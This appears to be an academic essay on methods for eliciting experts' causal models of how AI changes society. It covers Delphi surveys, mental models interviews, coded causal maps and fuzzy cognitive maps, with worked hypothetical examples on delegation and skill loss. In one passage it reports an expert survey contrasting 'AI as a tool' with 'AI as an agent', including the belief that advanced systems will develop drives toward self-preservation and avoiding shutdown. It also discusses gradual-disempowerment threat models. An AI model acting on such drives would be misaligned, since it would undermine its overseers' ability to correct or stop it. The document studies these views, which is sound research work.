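# Eliciting experts' causal models of how AI changes society

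## What a causal model tells us that a probability does not

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for drawing out and recording a person's judgments. Researchers use it where direct data are thin, as they are for the long-run effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on society. In most elicitations on AI, researchers ask for a number, such as the probability of a catastrophe or the year in which machines will match people at some task. Less often, they ask for the causal model behind the number, meaning the expert's account of what causes what. They collect these accounts through interviews, diagrams, questionnaires and arranged debates, and have recently begun using language models to extract causal claims from text. Such accounts matter most for slow changes, such as the handing over of decisions to AI, the loss of human skill and shifts of power, because these may never produce a single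 event to which anyone could attach a probability.

### What a numerical survey yields

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from MIT FutureTech, is one of the larger numerical surveys. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and comments between rounds, and may revise their own answers. For each risk they knew about on a list of 24, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a non-monetary harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

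The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as they do now. Dangerous capabilities, such as AI systems' ability to deceive people or design weapons, had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. The experts put power centralization at 18%, or 11% if the world takes "pragmatic", cost-effective countermeasures. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or above even with those countermeasures.

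A government with limited money can use such a ranking, but it contains much less about why the experts expect harm, through what steps, or what would stop it. Power centralization, for example, was given 18%. In the written comments, one panelist worried that established firms would squeeze out new ones through their hold on computing power and distribution. Another imagined the largest AI companies selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance. These are different processes and call for different laws. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panelists may have imagined different causal pathways to the same threshold, and different policies under "pragmatic". Some of the largest drops between the two scenarios came in risks that had started high, and the researchers could not tell whether the experts thought those risks were easier to fix or the higher numbers had more room to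 fall. The researchers also did not ask the experts which countermeasures would work.

Two people can give the same probability of catastrophe while thinking of different outcomes. One panelist calculated that if a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 are out of work for a year, the loss is $100 billion. That counts as a catastrophe on the survey's scale, but the panelist pointed out that it could happen on the way to a flourishing future. Someone else who enters the same percentage may be thinking of a dictatorship.

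This format captures slow change especially poorly. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may find the thresholds easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social and economic shifts. Overreliance on AI ranked only 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but it came eighth when all the panelists picked the three risks that concerned them most. The researchers suggest that the experts may have reacted to prominent risks outside their own fields, or may have given weight to something the severity scale misses. The panelists' comments lend some support to the second explanation. One wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Another described people handing more and more decisions to tools owned by two companies, losing the ability to think critically, and so increasing the owners' influence.

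That last comment is a small causal model. But nobody asked the rest of the panel about its steps, and only three to five selected comments per risk were published, so there is no way to tell how many of the 272 panelists would accept the chain or which step the others would dispute.

### Ignorance, randomness and scores

Lohn (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an apocalypse.) He argues that probability suits the subject poorly. He distinguishes randomness, which is not knowing which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, which is not knowing what is on the faces.

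Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, you would estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six sides, and as many as four sides could have one, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower number Belief and the higher number Plausibility, and the gap between them comes from ignorance. He argues that ignorance makes up most of the uncertainty about AI, because the catastrophes people worry about have no history of repeated events, and future technology will meet social and political systems that nobody understands well.

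The same probability can represent very different states of mind. Lohn divides an expert's view into three shares that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will come (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 gives a probability of 25%. So does an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, who has almost no evidence either way.

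Large disagreements can mislead in a similar way. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, skeptics put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned experts put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn calculates that both groups could still see the same amount of evidence for catastrophe (C = 0.0005) and differ only in how much evidence they see against it and how much they think they don't know. He doesn't claim that this was the case, and the researchers hadn't asked the questions that would have shown whether it was.

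His remedy is to also ask experts how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. This takes little effort and would probably help. But the answers are still numbers, so they would show how unsure an expert is without showing what the expert is unsure about, such as whether firms will hand decisions to AI or whether voters will accept it if they do.

A good argument for probabilities is that anyone can score them. If half of the events to which a forecaster gave 10% happen, the forecaster is doing badly. Mechanisms are harder to check. The predicted outcome may have a different cause, or the mechanism may work as described while something stronger cancels its effect, and a person with a good story can usually explain either result. Lohn concedes that analysts have had more practice at giving probabilities than at estimating Belief and Plausibility, and that the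 rules for combining several experts' Beliefs can produce odd and conflicting results.

The reply is strong for events that recur often and resolve soon. It is much weaker for the MIT figures, because the five years to 2030 will happen only once, and Saeri and colleagues describe the values as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies (a calibrated 10% comes true about one time in ten). Researchers can sometimes test individual steps of a mechanism before the final outcome is known. For example, they can study today whether people who rely on AI at work lose skill, without waiting to see who governs in 2050. A sensible survey would therefore ask the same people for both a causal model and a probability, since a probability at least commits experts to a claim they could otherwise evade with a good story.

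### Gradual disempowerment as a causal argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) combines delegation, loss of skill and shifts of power in an argument that people could lose control of their civilization without any AI system ever seizing it. This is one of several positions, and it is much discussed and contested.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. They think this dependence does more to keep these systems serving people than anyone notices, since nobody has ever seen them run without people.

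AI then reduces the dependence. As AI systems get better at decisions about investment or supply chains, firms that keep close human oversight fall behind firms that delegate more. Competition pushes managers to delegate whether or not they want an economy run by machines, and governments feel similar pressure from rival states. Human skill declines too, sometimes before AI takes over a task, because firms and workers have less reason to pay for training once the task looks likely to go to AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". With fewer skilled people available, the switch to AI becomes harder to avoid.

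Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given citizens leverage. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on revenue from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their populations. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits might also need its citizens less and become less responsive to them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to rein in a failing one can simply move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for example, citizens would depend on state support, which would give the state economic leverage over them. They also don't count on people noticing in time and stopping the process, because the companies that profit from AI can spend their profits on shaping policy and public opinion, which brings them further profits.

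Spelling out the steps shows where someone could intervene, which a probability cannot do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts the economic part of the argument into a flowchart in which AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, people lose paid work, and they eventually cannot afford what they need to live. The paper concludes that much of the work lies later in the chain, in managing how society integrates AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

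Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and historical analogy, and do not measure how strongly any one step leads to the next. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their argument contains only feedback that makes the danger worse and none that would hinder it, such as organized opposition, open conflict or a change in how the public understands AI. This is slightly overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss elections, strikes and protest and give reasons why AI would weaken them. The objection is stronger when applied to resistance that grows because people are losing influence. Such resistance would slow the process, but we cannot work out from incentives alone whether it would be strong enough.

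### Causal maps, and experts A and B

A disagreement like this is easier to handle when it is drawn as a causal map, a diagram of what a person believes causes what. Each item in the map is a concept, something that can rise or fall. An arrow from one concept to another is called a link. Each link has a plus sign if the two concepts move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. The signs don't indicate whether a change is good or bad. For example, a plus on the link from competitive pressure to delegation means that more pressure brings more delegation and less pressure brings less.

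Two hypothetical experts, A and B, draw maps with the same five concepts: competitive pressure to use AI, delegation of decisions to AI, practiced human skill, human ability to check AI, and public influence over institutions. They agree on four of the five links.

| Link | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure → delegation | + | + |
| Delegation → practiced skill | − | − |
| Practiced skill → ability to check AI | + | + |
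| Ability to check AI → public influence | + | + |
| Ability to check AI → delegation | − | + |

Both experts think that competition pushes organizations to delegate decisions to AI, and that people who stop making decisions get out of practice and become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. They also think that the public has little control over an institution whose own staff cannot check the AI it relies on.

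The last row is a disputed link, which one expert asserts and another denies, reverses or gives the opposite sign. A gives it a minus because A thinks people defer when they cannot check. For example, a loan officer who can no longer tell a sound assessment from a poor one accepts whatever the system recommends. A panelist in the study by Saeri and colleagues made a similar point, that because the tools are nearly accurate, people lose their suspicion over time and end up trusting them for everything. B gives the link a plus because B thinks organizations delegate only what they can check. A hospital whose doctors cannot review an AI system's readings, for example, does not use the system for diagnosis.

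On both maps, arrows run from delegation to skill, from skill to checking, and from checking back to delegation, forming a feedback loop. A feedback loop is reinforcing if it amplifies a change and balancing if it counters one. If competition raises delegation a little, skill falls on both maps, and the ability to check falls with it. Weaker checking then raises delegation further on A's map, so the loop is reinforcing. On B's map the loop is balancing, because weaker checking lowers delegation and reverses part of the original rise.

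A quick way to classify a loop is to multiply the signs around it. A's loop has two minuses, and (−)(+)(−) = +, so it is reinforcing. B's has one, and (−)(+)(+) = −, so it is balancing. The two maps differ in only one of their five signs, but that is enough to change the type of loop. A's map now has the self-reinforcing structure of the gradual disempowerment argument, while B's contains the kind of hindering feedback that Jedlička finds missing from that argument.

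The signs on a map's links show the direction of each effect but not its size. A reinforcing loop with weak links may die out, and a balancing loop may slow a decline without halting it, so B can still expect the public to lose influence if competition is fierce. How far things go depends on the strengths of the links, and with those one can compute a map's consequences. A and B could therefore both answer "30%" if a survey asked them how likely it is that the public will have lost much of its influence by 2040. The survey would record that they agree, even though A got there through the reinforcing loop and B through a gloomier view of competition.

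They would disagree about what to do. Suppose a government pays to train staff to check AI. On A's map, better checking reduces delegation, so people keep more of their practice and the training yields more than it cost. On B's map, better checking lets organizations delegate more, which erodes some of the skill that checking requires. B may well still support the program, but will expect less from it.

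The two maps also show where to look for evidence. Researchers could study whether organizations whose staff have become worse at checking AI then delegate more decisions to it or fewer. Both experts may be right, because A's reason is about people and B's is about organizations. A hospital can keep AI out of its official procedures while its tired doctors quietly rely on it. In that case, "delegation of decisions to AI" covers two different things, and the experts would have to split the concept before they could tell whether they disagree.

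## Interviews that compare expert and lay beliefs

If a researcher had given A and B a questionnaire with the item "delegating decisions to AI reduces human skill", both would have ticked it, and nobody could have told whether they already believed it or got the idea from the form. Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, counts this among the most serious problems with surveys of what people know. In the 1990s, Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed an alternative called the mental models approach, in which lay people first talk freely about a subject and researchers then compare their causal beliefs with a diagram built by experts.

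In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and two colleagues (2001) wanted to improve public information about hazards such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. They complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what to tell people without checking what people already believe. So they had in mind a lay audience and a hazard that experts understand fairly well, but a study of AI and society may have neither.

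### From the experts' diagram to a tested message

The work starts with an influence diagram, which looks much like the maps of A and B but also includes decisions people can make, such as whether to test a house for radon. In their book *Risk Communication* (2001), the four researchers credit the diagram to decision analysts, who devised it to summarize uncertain choices.

Researchers can draw the diagram by following a hazard from exposure to effects, or by listing every relevant factor and then working out how they connect. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* used both methods. The researchers drafted a diagram from public health websites and revised it in discussions with experts.

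In the interviews that follow, the interviewer says "Tell me about radon" and lets the person talk. When the person stops, the interviewer repeats something they have said, for example that radon comes in through the basement, and asks for more. The interviewer waits until the later part of the interview to supply a little information and lead the person through how exposure happens and what it does.

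It is hard to interview people without giving them new information. Morgan recalls that his team first sent engineering graduate students with tape recorders to interview their friends about radon. Within minutes, most of the friends noticed that the student knew a lot about the subject and began interviewing the student. The team then hired a public health nurse and trained the nurse to repeat back what people said without adding anything new.

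Researchers next code the transcripts by comparing each statement with the experts' diagram. A statement may agree with an arrow, contradict one, or match nothing on the diagram. Arrows that nobody mentions may indicate gaps in lay knowledge.

Morgan reports that new concepts become rare after about 20 interviews if the audience is reasonably well defined. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If 10% of the audience holds a belief, and everyone who holds it mentions it, the probability that at least one of 20 randomly chosen people will mention it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. For a belief that only 2% hold, the probability is about 33%, so 20 interviews will miss many rare beliefs.

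The interviews are much worse at showing how common a belief is. If one person in 20 mentions it, the true share could easily be under 1% or as high as 25%. In an early interview about electromagnetic fields, one person said that radiation leaks out of nuclear power plants, travels along the power lines and leaks onto people. Morgan's team thought they had a serious problem, but later studies showed that few people believed this. In the third step, researchers therefore give a larger sample a fixed-answer questionnaire about the beliefs that came up in the interviews.

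In the last two steps, researchers write a message about the gaps and errors that matter for people's decisions and test it on readers. Morgan's team had people read a draft brochure on climate change aloud and discuss it line by line. They added a short overview after a group of blue-collar readers said they got lost.

### Radon, spray cans and the ozone hole

The radon interviews revealed a belief that the experts would hardly have thought to ask about, that radon contaminates a house permanently and nothing can be done. The questionnaire then showed that about a third of Americans believed this. Morgan considers the inference reasonable, since people had heard of long-lived radioactive waste and lasting contamination from pesticides, and nobody had told them that radon's decay products are short-lived. The Environmental Protection Agency's first brochure urged householders to test their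 homes. But someone who thought the damage was permanent might sensibly choose not to test, because they would learn from a bad result only that they had a problem they couldn't fix, and would then have to decide whether to tell a buyer.

The climate studies also found lay beliefs about mechanisms that don't appear in an expert diagram of warming. In *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994) interviewed lay people and found that many confused the greenhouse effect with the thinning of the ozone layer. One person in Morgan's sample transcripts said that the earth was warming because of holes in the atmosphere. Another suspected the space shuttle because it passes through the ozone layer.

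Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in a companion paper with the same title, turned the interviews into a questionnaire and gave it to 177 well-educated people. Most did not understand that carbon dioxide would be the main cause of any major warming and that burning fossil fuels is the largest source of carbon dioxide. The researchers surveyed two groups that were easy to reach, so the exact shares may not hold for the public as a whole, though a well-educated group would, if anything, be expected to do better than average.

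*Now what do people know about global climate change?* (Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues, 2010) compared those answers, collected in Pittsburgh in 1992, with answers from 2009. By 2009, people had begun to distinguish measures against climate change from good environmental practice in general, but many still did not appreciate the role of carbon dioxide and fossil fuels. A repeated questionnaire would also be useful for studying beliefs about AI, since people's beliefs about delegation and skill will probably change as they use the systems.

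There is less evidence that the resulting messages work. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of the literature up to early 2014, found over 100 papers that applied the approach but only 12 that described both writing a message and testing it. Five of the 12 reported assigning people to messages at random. All 12 found some benefit, usually improved knowledge, although the reviewers warn that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

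The knowledge tests are also circular, because the researchers who wrote the message usually wrote the questions too, and they took the right answers from the experts. A reader who learned the experts' mistakes would score just as well as one who learned their insights. One study also used clinical tests, whose results don't depend on what experts believe. Women who had seen the control materials were twice as likely to be diagnosed with a sexually transmitted disease as women who had watched the researchers' video. But one of the controls was a book with the same information, so the advantage may have come from the video format.

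### When the experts have no agreed diagram

The approach assumes that the experts' diagram is more accurate than lay people's beliefs. This is easy to defend for radon, because anyone can measure the gas in a basement, fix the house and measure again. A person who thinks the contamination is permanent is wrong. Bostrom writes in *Risk Perceptions* (1997) that knowledge of causal mechanisms often allows experts to predict risky processes much more reliably than uninformed people can.

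Experts can disagree a great deal. Bostrom describes research in which life scientists judged nuclear power riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more risk in it than scientists who worked as business consultants. If judgments vary with field and employer, the choice of experts influences what counts as a lay misconception. Bostrom concedes that misconceptions and disagreements are not always easy to tell apart.

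Johnson (1993), in *Advancing Understanding of Knowledge's Role in Lay Risk Perception*, goes further and criticizes using expert knowledge as the baseline. He thinks it encourages researchers to treat knowledge as a single scale with experts at the top. He points out that lay ignorance seems to upset experts most where their own knowledge is least certain, as with chemical wastes. When an event is rare or hypothetical, experts have to create "facts" from their own judgments. He also cites a survey in which toxicologists disagreed about how far animal tests apply to humans. Whether a lay person who doubted those tests was judged mistaken would depend on which toxicologist's diagram was the baseline.

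Johnson's objection has limited force against the radon work, where the important arrows rest on measurement. It applies much more strongly to the long-run effects of AI on society, because nobody has observed them and the experts disagree about the arrows themselves. When Morgan's team wrote questions about electromagnetic fields, they wanted every physicist or electrical engineer to give the same unambiguously correct answer. Researchers could apply this requirement to AI by giving the questionnaire to the experts before the public sees it. If they asked A and B whether weaker checking leads to more delegation, A would say yes and B no, so they could not use the question to mark anyone else's answer wrong.

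### What recent studies of AI beliefs measure

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the general public with academic AI experts. It builds on the psychometric model of risk, in which people typically rate technologies on scales, and examines how each group trades off risk, benefit and overall value. Such ratings can show a gap between the groups without explaining it. If the public rates AI in hiring as riskier than experts do, people may believe that employers cannot check the system, or they may understand it as well as the experts do and simply want a human to judge them. A better explanation of how the system works might help only in the first case.

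*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer to the structure of experts' beliefs, although it concerns catastrophe rather than gradual change. It sorts statements into two groups, "AI as a tool" and "AI as an agent". The tool group includes the claims that future AI systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. The agent group includes the claim that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Experts with less exposure to AI safety concepts tended more toward the tool beliefs. One such concept is instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to systems with very different goals.

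Bostrom's difficulty also arises among experts. Experts who are less familiar with these concepts may hold a misconception and would change their minds if they learned the arguments. Or perhaps people who already worry about AI seek out the concepts, while others know enough to doubt that the subject deserves their time. A correlation cannot show which explanation is right. When experts know the concepts well but still reject the agent beliefs, interviewers could at least ask them which step in the argument they think fails.

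Both studies rely on ratings or on agreement with prepared statements, so they do not produce diagrams of how delegation, skill and public influence affect one another. A mental models interview could begin with "Tell me about AI in your work" and follow the person's own account. Researchers would then code the account against an expert diagram, which is difficult without a standard one.

### Several diagrams, or one that marks disputes

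In a hypothetical example, a researcher interviews a loan officer and codes three of her statements against the maps of A and B. The last column uses a single diagram on which the researcher has marked the link between checking and delegation as disputed.

| Loan officer's statement | A's map | B's map | Map with disputes marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hardly ever work out a case myself now, so I'm rusty." | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees with an undisputed link |
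| "None of us can check it anymore, so we go with what it says." | Agrees | Contradicts | Takes A's side of a disputed link |
| "Customers trust me less since we got it." | No place | No place | No place |

If the researcher used only B's map, they would count the second statement as a misconception and might try to correct it in a brochure. A majority vote among experts would not solve this. If most experts sided with B, the researcher would still count the loan officer as wrong for sharing expert A's view.

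Using both maps avoids the problem, because researchers can report how many interviewees agree with each expert on each link without first deciding which expert is right. But they have to code every transcript once per map. With 30 experts, they would probably have to sort those with similar maps into a few groups and code against one map per group.

A single map with marked disputes takes less work and is easier to read. Researchers could still test lay people's knowledge of the undisputed links and record which side they take on the others. This works well for A and B, who use the same five concepts and disagree about one sign. Two separate maps are better for the tool and agent beliefs, because an AI system's drive to preserve itself is central to one account and absent from the other. On a single map, the researcher would have to mark that concept and every arrow touching it as disputed,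 which would make it hard to see either side's full reasoning.

Neither solution addresses the third statement, which fits no expert's map. In a radon study, researchers might reasonably suspect that such a statement was wrong or irrelevant. Here the experts' maps could be missing a concept, because the loan officer sees customers every day and the experts may not. Johnson makes a similar point about farmers, who can be skeptical of expert facts because they know how much conditions vary from place to place. One remedy is to let more kinds of people help build the expert diagram. The review of the approach describes a project on flood warnings that did this. Loan officers, nurses and teachers could contribute a lot on delegation and skill, but not as much on whether governments will need citizens less, because nobody can observe that from a workplace.

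Some beliefs about AI are plainly wrong, and researchers could not say so if they treated every lay belief as one more perspective. The undisputed links provide a partial standard, but A and B could both be mistaken about them, so researchers should check those links against direct evidence where possible.

The interview technique does not need an agreed standard, so researchers can also use it on experts. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and more so when their backgrounds differ. An economist and a computer scientist may both say "delegation" and mean different things, and an interviewer who keeps asking them to elaborate may notice. Morgan's figure of 20 interviews may be too low for a group that mixes several fields, so it would be safer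 to continue in each field until new concepts become rare. The main obstacle is experts' limited time. The Dutch researchers replaced their interviews with questionnaires because health professionals had so little time, but questionnaires do not let researchers follow up on what someone meant.

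## Causal maps drawn by or with experts

Experts who are too busy for an interview have often already written down what they think causes what, in papers, testimony or blog posts. A researcher can turn such a text into a causal map without meeting the expert. Researchers can also draw the map with the expert during an interview, or have several experts draw one map together in a workshop.

### Documents, interviews and workshops

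In *Structure of Decision* (1976), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his contributors mapped political leaders' beliefs from documents such as meeting records. A coder marks every passage in which the speaker claims that one thing affects another, and writes down the cause, the effect and the sign. The coder then merges different wordings of the same concept and joins the links into a map. Because the words were on record before the study began, the researcher cannot have influenced what the speaker said. But people often speak and write to persuade, and they leave out steps they think their audience already accepts, which the coder cannot ask them about.

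Colin Eden, a management researcher, developed a style of interview in which the interviewer writes down one of the person's concerns, then asks "Why does that matter?" to find its consequences and "How could that come about?" to find its causes. Eden also asks what the person is contrasting a concept with, which could be very useful for AI. By "delegation to AI", one expert may mean delegating to AI instead of to junior staff, while another may mean delegating instead of deciding for himself. The effects can differ, because a manager who always handed the work to juniors loses no practice of her own when she hands it to AI, although the juniors lose theirs.

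In *Ecological models based on people's knowledge* (2004), Uygar and Stacy Özesmi describe an interview in which people draw the map themselves. The interviewer first shows them a map of an unrelated subject, so that they learn how the arrows work without picking up ideas about their own subject. They then list the factors they think matter, draw arrows between them, and give each arrow a sign and a strength. This takes far longer than stating a probability, but experts can see the map as it grows and correct it on the spot, which the author of a document that someone else codes into a map usually can't do.

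In workshops, groups often build a causal loop diagram, a causal map on which they also trace and label the feedback loops. According to *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of higher education institutions* (2024), modelers identify the important variables, then record the links between them, and only then see the loops. A group has an advantage because its members know different parts of a loop. For example, a personnel manager may know that training budgets shrink once AI takes over a task, and an engineer may know what happens when nobody can check the system, but neither would be likely to draw the whole loop alone.

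The disadvantage is that groups tend to look for agreement. Causal Map, a website for practitioners, lists a 2026 project in which groups built causal loop maps for public services in the City of Casey, in Melbourne, and describes the result as a group map reached through facilitated consensus. Consensus suits a council that has to act on the map, but it is a poor way to study disagreement. If A and B were in the same workshop, they might settle on one sign for their disputed link, or leave out the arrow to avoid an argument, and the finished map would not show that they had disagreed. A facilitator can avoid this by having each of them draw a map alone first.

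### Coding two arguments about AI by hand

Coding a document into a causal map takes more decisions than the finished map suggests. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, government institutions will focus on whatever crisis provokes the most outrage, neglect slower dangers, and gradually remove people from decisions. Five consecutive sentences near the start set out this chain, and a coder might record them like this.

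| Sahoo's claim, in brief | Link | What the coder decided |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient | Outrage amplification → apparent cost of deliberation: + | To reword "look inefficient" as something that can rise or fall |
| Treating deliberation as inefficient makes deeper delegation rational | Apparent cost of deliberation → delegation: + | To assume that institutions do what is rational for them |
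| Deeper delegation wears down human capacity | Delegation → human capacity: − | To keep "capacity" apart from "practiced skill" |
| Lost capacity makes it impossible to contest decisions | Human capacity → ability to contest: + | To enter a plus, because both fall together |
| Impossible contestation makes disempowerment irreversible | Ability to contest → reversibility: + | To turn a claim about permanence into a concept |

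The assumption about rational institutions is fairly safe, since Sahoo says elsewhere in the paper that institutions will "rationally optimize" human judgment away. "Human capacity" is harder to equate with the "practiced skill" on the maps of A and B, because Sahoo's account of what people lose also includes social standing and the "cognitive infrastructure" for contesting decisions. A doctor could stay skilled and still lose the standing to overrule a machine. Merging the two concepts would make Sahoo and the experts appear to agree more than they do.

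The plus on the fourth link is easy to get wrong, because a sentence about one loss leading to another sounds negative.

For the last link, Sahoo describes a threshold: once capacity drops below a critical level, rebuilding it would have to compete for money with crisis response and AI systems, and no institution would find that worthwhile. A signed arrow cannot represent this threshold. A plus sign only shows that a little less contestation makes disempowerment a little less reversible, so the coder should note next to the map that the threshold is missing.

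These five links contain no feedback loop, and Sahoo calls them a single causal chain. But Sahoo later writes that reduced capacity "enables deeper delegation". If the coder counts "enables" as causing, this adds a negative link from human capacity to delegation. Together with the negative link from delegation to capacity, it forms a reinforcing loop, much like the one on A's map. A coder who stopped after the five sentences would have concluded that Sahoo doesn't think in loops. Axelrod found almost no feedback loops in the maps of political leaders, and part of the reason may be that people explain things one step at a time, even if they believe the whole system contains loops.

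Other authors give the coder much less to work with. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity or the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species. Their diagram shows two views of the causal chain from rising AI capability to loss of control. The coder can read the steps from the diagram but still has to decide whether each arrow means "causes" or only "comes before".

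Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis in words in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They write that a long causal chain separates increases in AI capability from effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed. "Effects on society" cannot rise or fall in any clear sense, so the coder splits it into benefits and harms, as their next sentence allows, and draws a plus link from deployment to each. The coder also adds a plus link from capability to deployment, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't state in those words but which the chain requires.

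The map now omits the point they care about most, which is that the chain is long. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 Persuasion interview, Narayanan says that many bottlenecks lie between a rise in capability and its effects, which he expects to take decades. The coder could add "bottlenecks" as a concept with a negative arrow to deployment. But Narayanan seems to mean that bottlenecks slow the passage from capability to deployment. Showing that would require an arrow that points to another arrow, and on an ordinary causal map arrows can only point to concepts.

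A missing arrow in a causal map may mean that the author rejects the link, has never thought about it, or was writing about something else. The coded sentences don't mention skill, so comparing the two maps doesn't show that Sahoo believes delegation destroys human capacity and that Narayanan and Kapoor deny it. An interviewer could ask one question to find out why an arrow is missing.

Recommendations are worth coding too, because most contain a causal belief. Sahoo wants people to keep deliberating over important government decisions because deliberation "atrophies through disuse", which implies a positive link from practice to the capacity to deliberate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience against both catastrophic and more diffuse risks, which implies a negative link from resilience to harms. A coder should mark such links as inferred so that a second coder can reject them. Language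 models can also draw maps from text, as *The Agentic Leash* (2026) demonstrates with a Wall Street Journal article on AI by Henry Kissinger and colleagues.

### Fuzzy cognitive maps

A researcher needs the strength of each link to work out how far delegation will go when competition increases it and weaker checking reduces it. A fuzzy cognitive map is a causal map that gives each link a weight between −1 and 1. *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, traces the idea to a 1986 paper by Bart Kosko. Social scientists have used these maps for problems in which people and natural systems affect each other, and *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) notes that they also help research teams communicate across disciplines. Experts seldom think in decimals, so an interviewer may ask whether a link is weak, medium or strong and convert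 the answer to a number afterwards.

The weights go into a link matrix, with causes in the rows and effects in the columns. Suppose A and B agree on the strengths of the four links they share, and give the disputed link the same strength but opposite signs.

| Cause ↓ / Effect → | Pressure | Delegation | Skill | Checking | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
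| Delegation | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Practiced skill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ability to check AI | 0 | −0.5 (A) or +0.5 (B) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Public influence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero means that one concept has no direct effect on another. In maps coded from documents, however, a link that the author never mentioned gets the same zero as one that the author denied.

Each concept also has a value, which changes from step to step. In this example, 0 is the concept's usual level, positive values are above it, and negative values are below it. To find a concept's next value, one multiplies the present value of each of its causes by the weight of the link, adds up the results, and squashes the sum so that it stays within bounds:

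next value of j = f(w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + wₙⱼxₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the current values of the concepts, w₁ⱼ is the weight of the link from concept 1 to concept j, and f is the squashing function. A common choice for f is the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It hardly changes small numbers (0.1 stays about 0.1) but compresses large ones (2 becomes 0.96).

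Suppose competitive pressure rises to 1 and stays there, while everything else starts at 0. In the first step, delegation rises to tanh(0.6 × 1), or 0.54. In the second, skill falls to tanh(−0.7 × 0.54), or −0.36, and in the third, the ability to check AI falls to −0.28. Both experts' maps give the same numbers up to this point. In the fourth step, the lower ability to check AI affects delegation through the disputed link. Delegation rises to tanh(0.6 + 0.5 × 0.28), or 0.63, in A's map and falls to tanh(0.6 − 0.5 × 0.28), or 0.43, in B's.

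The changes then get smaller with every trip around the loop, until the values reach a fixed point, where they stop moving. The first two columns of numbers below show each expert's fixed point.

| Concept | A | B | A, with training | B, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Practiced skill | −0.42 | −0.30 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Ability to check AI | −0.33 | −0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
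| Public influence | −0.19 | −0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Delegation doesn't keep growing on A's map, even though the loop is reinforcing, because the three weights around the loop multiply to 0.28. Each trip therefore returns at most 28% of a change in delegation. Without the disputed link, delegation would settle at 0.54, so the link raises delegation by about 0.11 on A's map and lowers it by about 0.09 on B's.

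In a what-if run, the researcher changes something and computes the new fixed point. The last two columns show the result if the government trains staff to check AI, which the researcher enters as a constant push of 0.3 on the ability to check. Before rounding, that ability rises by 0.34 on A's map, where the loop amplifies the push, and by 0.25 on B's, where the loop counters it.

Public influence ends up almost the same on both maps, so the experts would agree that the training helps. They would disagree about delegation, which falls from 0.64 to 0.53 on A's map and rises from 0.45 to 0.54 on B's. Researchers could check whether delegation fell or rose in organizations that have already trained their staff.

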